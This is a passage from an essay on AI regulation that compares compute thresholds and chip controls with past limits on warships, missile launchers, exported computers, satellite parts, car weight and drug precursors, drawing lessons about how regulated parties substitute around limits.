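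By these standards, a ban on reinforcement learning looks more like the stem-cell limit, because fine-tuning on successful attempts is a close substitute that outsiders would struggle to detect. A ban on designs that let a model reason without writing its steps down looks more like the CFC ban, because developers could go back to ordinary transformers, which already work well. But chemists knew that chlorine was destroying the ozone layer, while the evidence against these designs is much weaker. Better pretraining can also make reasoning less visible, so a legislator could ban the designs and still lose the readable reasoning the ban was meant to protect.

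## How did limits on size, quantity or ingredients reshape other technologies?

A limit on a quantity leaves people free to use any method that stays within it. Governments have limited the size of warships, the number of missile launchers, the speed of exported computers, foreign sales of satellites with American parts, and trade in chemicals used to make drugs. Japan ties a car's fuel economy target to its weight. A limit on computing power has the same basic design, so these older rules suggest how AI developers might respond to it.

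### Cruisers built to the limit

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were spending heavily on ever larger battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty capped each navy's total battleship tonnage and limited any new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The five governments also agreed to stop most battleship building for ten years, and they scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

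The negotiators limited the size of cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships, but not their number. A cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. They set the tonnage limit above the size of most cruisers built during the war, partly because Britain wanted to keep a few big ones it had nearly finished. A navy with 7,000-ton cruisers had to expect to meet 10,000-ton ones, so the maximum soon became the standard. The five navies built nearly 60 cruisers with 8-inch guns between the wars, most of them close to 10,000 tons.

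The treaty didn't count fuel towards a ship's weight, and designers of the early cruisers saved more weight by using thin armour. Some navies cheated, with several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeding 11,000 tons, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect them.

In 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed to cap their numbers of cruisers with 8-inch guns. Japan then built four large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and the other two navies built similar ships in response. Japan had designed its new cruisers to take bigger guns later. It left the treaties at the end of 1936 and fitted the bigger guns a few years later.

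The treaty's limits held back battleships, the ships governments most wanted to stop paying for. But the United States and Japan each turned two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers proved more important than battleships in the Pacific war.

Naval architects could save some weight with welding and lighter engines, but a 10,000-ton cruiser of 1936 was not several times as powerful as one of 1926. Better training methods have improved what AI developers get from a fixed amount of computing power far faster than naval architects improved cruisers of a fixed weight.

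### More warheads on the same missiles

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the SALT I accords to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The agreement did not limit warheads, partly because satellites could count silos and submarines but could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The United States also led in fitting one missile with several warheads aimed at different targets, and did not want to give up that lead.

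The United States had begun adding warheads in 1970. By about 1978 its missile force looked like this:

| US missile | Launchers | Separately aimed warheads on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Minuteman II and Titan II | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Poseidon (on submarines) | 496 | About 10 | 4,960 |
| Polaris (on submarines) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| All | 1,710 | | About 7,270 |

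With one warhead per missile, the 1,710 American launchers could have struck 1,710 targets. The Soviet Union began putting multiple warheads on its missiles later than the United States, but its total number of missile warheads roughly tripled between 1972 and 1980. It also replaced many of its lighter missiles with a larger type that carried six warheads. Warhead numbers were not limited until the START treaty of 1991, which assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and let inspectors check.

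SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each could carry. A compute cap has the same weakness, because it limits the number of operations used to train a model but not how much each operation contributes to the model's capability. The United States took about eight years to multiply its warheads per launcher by 4.25. If training efficiency triples every year, AI developers would make the same gain in 16 months. The weight a rocket can lift also limits how many warheads it can carry, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on what developers can get from a given number of operations.

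### Heavier cars for an easier target

Japan has set fuel economy standards since 1979, with easier targets for heavier cars. The target falls in steps, so adding a few kilograms to a car may give it a much easier target. Suppose the rule requires 16 kilometres per litre for cars under 1,300 kg and 14 for cars at or above that weight. A car that weighs 1,220 kg and gets 14.8 falls short. If its maker adds 80 kg and fuel economy drops to 14.2, the car exceeds its target even though it burns more fuel than before.

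Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for this response in nearly 18,000 yearly records of car models sold between 2001 and 2013. The average weight rose from 1,241 to 1,477 kg, but that proves little, because buyers may have wanted bigger cars. Clustering at the rule's weight steps is much better evidence. Buyers have no reason to prefer a car of exactly 1,300 kg to one of 1,290, so without the rule the number of models should change smoothly with weight. Instead, the 10-kilogram band at each step held more than twice as many models as the bands around it. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved with them.

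To measure the response, Ito and Sallee drew a smooth curve through the number of models at all other weights. They treated the excess above the curve as cars that manufacturers had made heavier because of the rule. They estimated that these cars made up 10% of all models and had gained 110 kg on average. They put the cost at around $1 billion a year, a rough figure based on the extra deaths that heavier cars cause among people outside them.

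Weight-based targets also have a benefit, since a single target for every car would require far more of companies that make large ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based rule was more efficient than a single target only when companies could not trade credits. With trading, a single target let companies that found it expensive to improve their cars pay others to do more, and it gave no company a reason to add weight.

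An AI regulator could look for the same kind of evidence, such as a cluster of models trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations. But developers release far fewer large models than carmakers release cars, and outsiders' estimates of training compute are usually too rough to reveal a narrow cluster. Carmakers responded to their rule by making cars that burned more fuel, although the rule was meant to reduce fuel use. By contrast, a developer who trains less to stay below a compute threshold will probably end up with a weaker model, which some legislators would welcome.

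### Computers that outgrew the limit

The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the American limit on the speed of exported computers. Officials feared that Russia, China and other countries would use fast machines to design nuclear weapons or break codes. They measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export computers above a set speed.

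McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace how the limit rose. From 1996, these are the figures for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia:

| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Commerce Department's first definition in this series |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and wider uses |
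| 1996 | 7,000 | A study expected machines this fast to be impossible to control by 1997 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid change in the computer industry |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Faster mass-market processors on the way |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | A 26,000-MTOPS machine expected in early 2001 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Fast computers widely available, including linked ones |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors expected |

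The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004, a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1992 rule would have treated it as a supercomputer.

The evidence behind these increases was often weak. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the congressional audit office, GAO, criticised the Stanford University study that officials had relied on in 1996. The study described computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS as "uncontrollable" without calculating what it would cost to control them. GAO found that countries such as China could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American companies without restrictions. After the 1996 change, the number of licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 computers. An IBM subsidiary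 pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

Industry also pressed for higher limits. The 2002 increase began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the government named ten companies that would sell 32-processor servers using a new Intel chip by early 2002. GAO contacted them and found that only one was making such a machine.

By then, however, buyers could also get around the limit by linking ordinary computers, which needed no licence, and dividing a calculation among them. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about 20 of them had a combined theoretical speed of 70,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built linked systems of about that speed, two and a half times the new limit. It includes photographs of linked systems at Clemson University in South Carolina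 and at a research centre in India, and concludes that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

Linked machines were an imperfect substitute for a single fast computer. They work well when a calculation divides into independent parts, but less well when each part constantly needs results from the others. If a job takes one computer 100 hours, twenty could do the arithmetic in 5, but spending another 15 hours exchanging data would bring the total to 20. Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that linked systems were harder to operate than to build. In 2002, the State Department thought linking had made effective control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a linked system could not match a single fast machine. The higher limit let countries buy machines they had struggled to build themselves.

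A computer's speed was also an uncertain guide to the danger it posed. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) argued that the controls could work only if important military problems needed fast computers, hostile countries had the skills to use them, and the machines had features that made control possible. A government study from the same year found that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned all testing. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had just gathered data from their own tests. American engineers had designed the first nuclear bombs with slide rules, and a country building a simple first bomb needed only personal computers.

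Nobody knows what U.S. export controls on computers achieved, because the government did not systematically study how other countries used the computers. In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful measure of their speed was available, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. In December 2005, the countries that coordinate such controls adopted a new measure of speed.

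A compute threshold for AI counts all the operations in a training run, however many machines perform them, so it avoids the loophole that most weakened the computer rule. Export limits on individual chips are more like that rule, and companies have linked weaker chips to get around them.

Pressure to raise the limit will probably return with AI, though. In the 1990s, officials raised the limit whenever ordinary products were about to cross it, even though the machines this exempted could run many military programs. The 1998 study listed 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. When cheaper computing brings universities and small firms over today's AI thresholds, legislators will have a similar reason to exempt them, whether or not their models are safe.

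### Satellites without American parts

In 1998, the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the companies might have passed technology to China while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. One worry was that their advice after failed launches had helped China improve its rockets, and therefore its missiles.

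Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts onto the US list of munitions in March 1999. Foreign companies then needed the State Department's permission to sell a satellite abroad if it contained a listed American part. In practice, this prevented China from launching such satellites.

The French company Alcatel Space, now Thales Alenia Space, began offering satellites without listed American parts. China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. The company sold only a few and stopped in 2013, after some of the parts turned out to have been on the American list.

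American companies blamed the rule for a large loss of business. Their share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the mid-2000s, according to an often quoted figure. An aerospace trade group later estimated the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a US government survey, companies attributed roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the rule between 2003 and 2006. The two dollar estimates cover different years and count different things, but both come from companies that wanted looser rules.

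The fall in market share had other causes too. Demand for communications satellites collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000, and European manufacturers had been improving for years. The market is also so small that a few contracts can look like a trend. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each order is five percentage points of market share. American companies probably lost some sales because of the rule, since Thales would otherwise have had little reason to redesign its satellites, but nobody has shown that the rule caused most of the decline.

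Congress had put commercial satellites on the munitions list by law, so no president could remove them alone. Congress restored the president's power to do so in January 2013, and most commercial satellites came off the list in late 2014, though the restrictions on China remained.

European companies already knew how to build satellites and had to replace only certain parts. A developer who wants to avoid American rules on AI chips has a harder task, because few companies can make advanced ones.

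### Methamphetamine from a different ingredient

For many years, most producers of methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, made it from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. In mid-1995, US authorities shut down suppliers who were diverting these chemicals to drug producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next:

| Measure | Change | Time to recover |
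|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but there was no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime. The effect was large for a single operation, and thousands of people may have avoided hospital, even though producers soon found other suppliers.

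Mexico, the main foreign source of the drug for American users, restricted imports of the same chemicals from 2005 and announced a full ban in 2007. The Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* reports that supply fell in 2007 and early 2008. By late 2008, producers had found new smuggling routes and related chemicals that Mexico did not regulate. They also turned to a different method based on phenyl-2-propanone, or P2P.

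The United States had largely ended domestic use of the P2P method by restricting P2P in 1980, according to the Press Herald. The newspaper quotes a spokesman for the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) as saying that the method's share of tested American samples rose from 50% to 85% in little more than a year, by the third quarter of 2011. DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025) shows that P2P had become the main route, and that average purity was 95.5%, higher than before the 1995 operation. Producers had also learned to isolate the more potent form of the drug.

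Success varied widely among such controls. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures and judged 14 of them effective. The failures mostly had one of three causes:

- The measure covered chemicals that producers did not use.
- It affected only small laboratories, for instance by limiting sales in pharmacies.
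- Producers or dealers found another source. One study estimated that American rules more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but imports from Mexico cancelled 62% to 83% of the effect on price.

Limits on ingredients typically affected the methamphetamine market for between four months and two years. A 1989 American law disrupted the heroin market for two to five years. Giommoni and colleagues attribute the difference to methamphetamine producers' ability to switch ingredients and move laboratories more easily than producers of heroin and cocaine.

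The longest-lasting effect came from restricting a substitute chemical. The 1989 law had restricted potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use. In the early 2000s, American production and exports of sodium permanganate, which works as a substitute, rose sharply. After the United States restricted that too in 2006, cocaine prices doubled and the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32%. The effects showed little sign of fading after five to eight years. Other events may have contributed. Giommoni and colleagues suggest checking whether other countries that import South American cocaine had a shortage at about the same time, as they should have if the rule caused it.

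Drug producers need more ingredients for every batch, so even a short interruption in supply reduces output. An AI developer needs the computing power for training only once, and can then copy the finished model almost for free. If controls on chips failed for a few months, the effects could therefore last much longer.

### What makes people switch

Substitution weakened a rule most when what it limited was only loosely tied to what governments feared. A launcher could carry one warhead or ten, and an American part inside a satellite had little to do with advice about Chinese rockets. A chemical that producers cannot do without is tied much more closely to drug production. The drug review is better evidence for this pattern than any single history because it compares many measures, and the successful ones removed a critical ingredient at least temporarily. Training compute falls in between,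 since better algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation all change how much of it a developer needs.

People tend to switch faster when the alternative takes less time and money. Japanese carmakers could add 110 kg without designing a new car, and methamphetamine producers already had another method to return to. Alcatel had to find replacements for parts throughout a satellite, which took years, and the result attracted few buyers. For AI developers, distillation costs much less than making an advanced chip. A chip limit should therefore stay effective longer against a company that must train a leading model from scratch than against one that can copy much of what it needs from a rival's model.

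Fast revision helps only if governments use it to close gaps. American officials raised the computer limit seven times between 1993 and 2002, and the last increases came partly because linked machines had already made the limit ineffective. The restriction on sodium permanganate did close a gap, by extending an old rule to a substitute chemical, but it came 17 years after the original law. To close a gap in the EU's compute threshold in time, the European Commission would need to know what developers were using as a substitute, and be willing to tighten the rule while companies were asking for a looser one.
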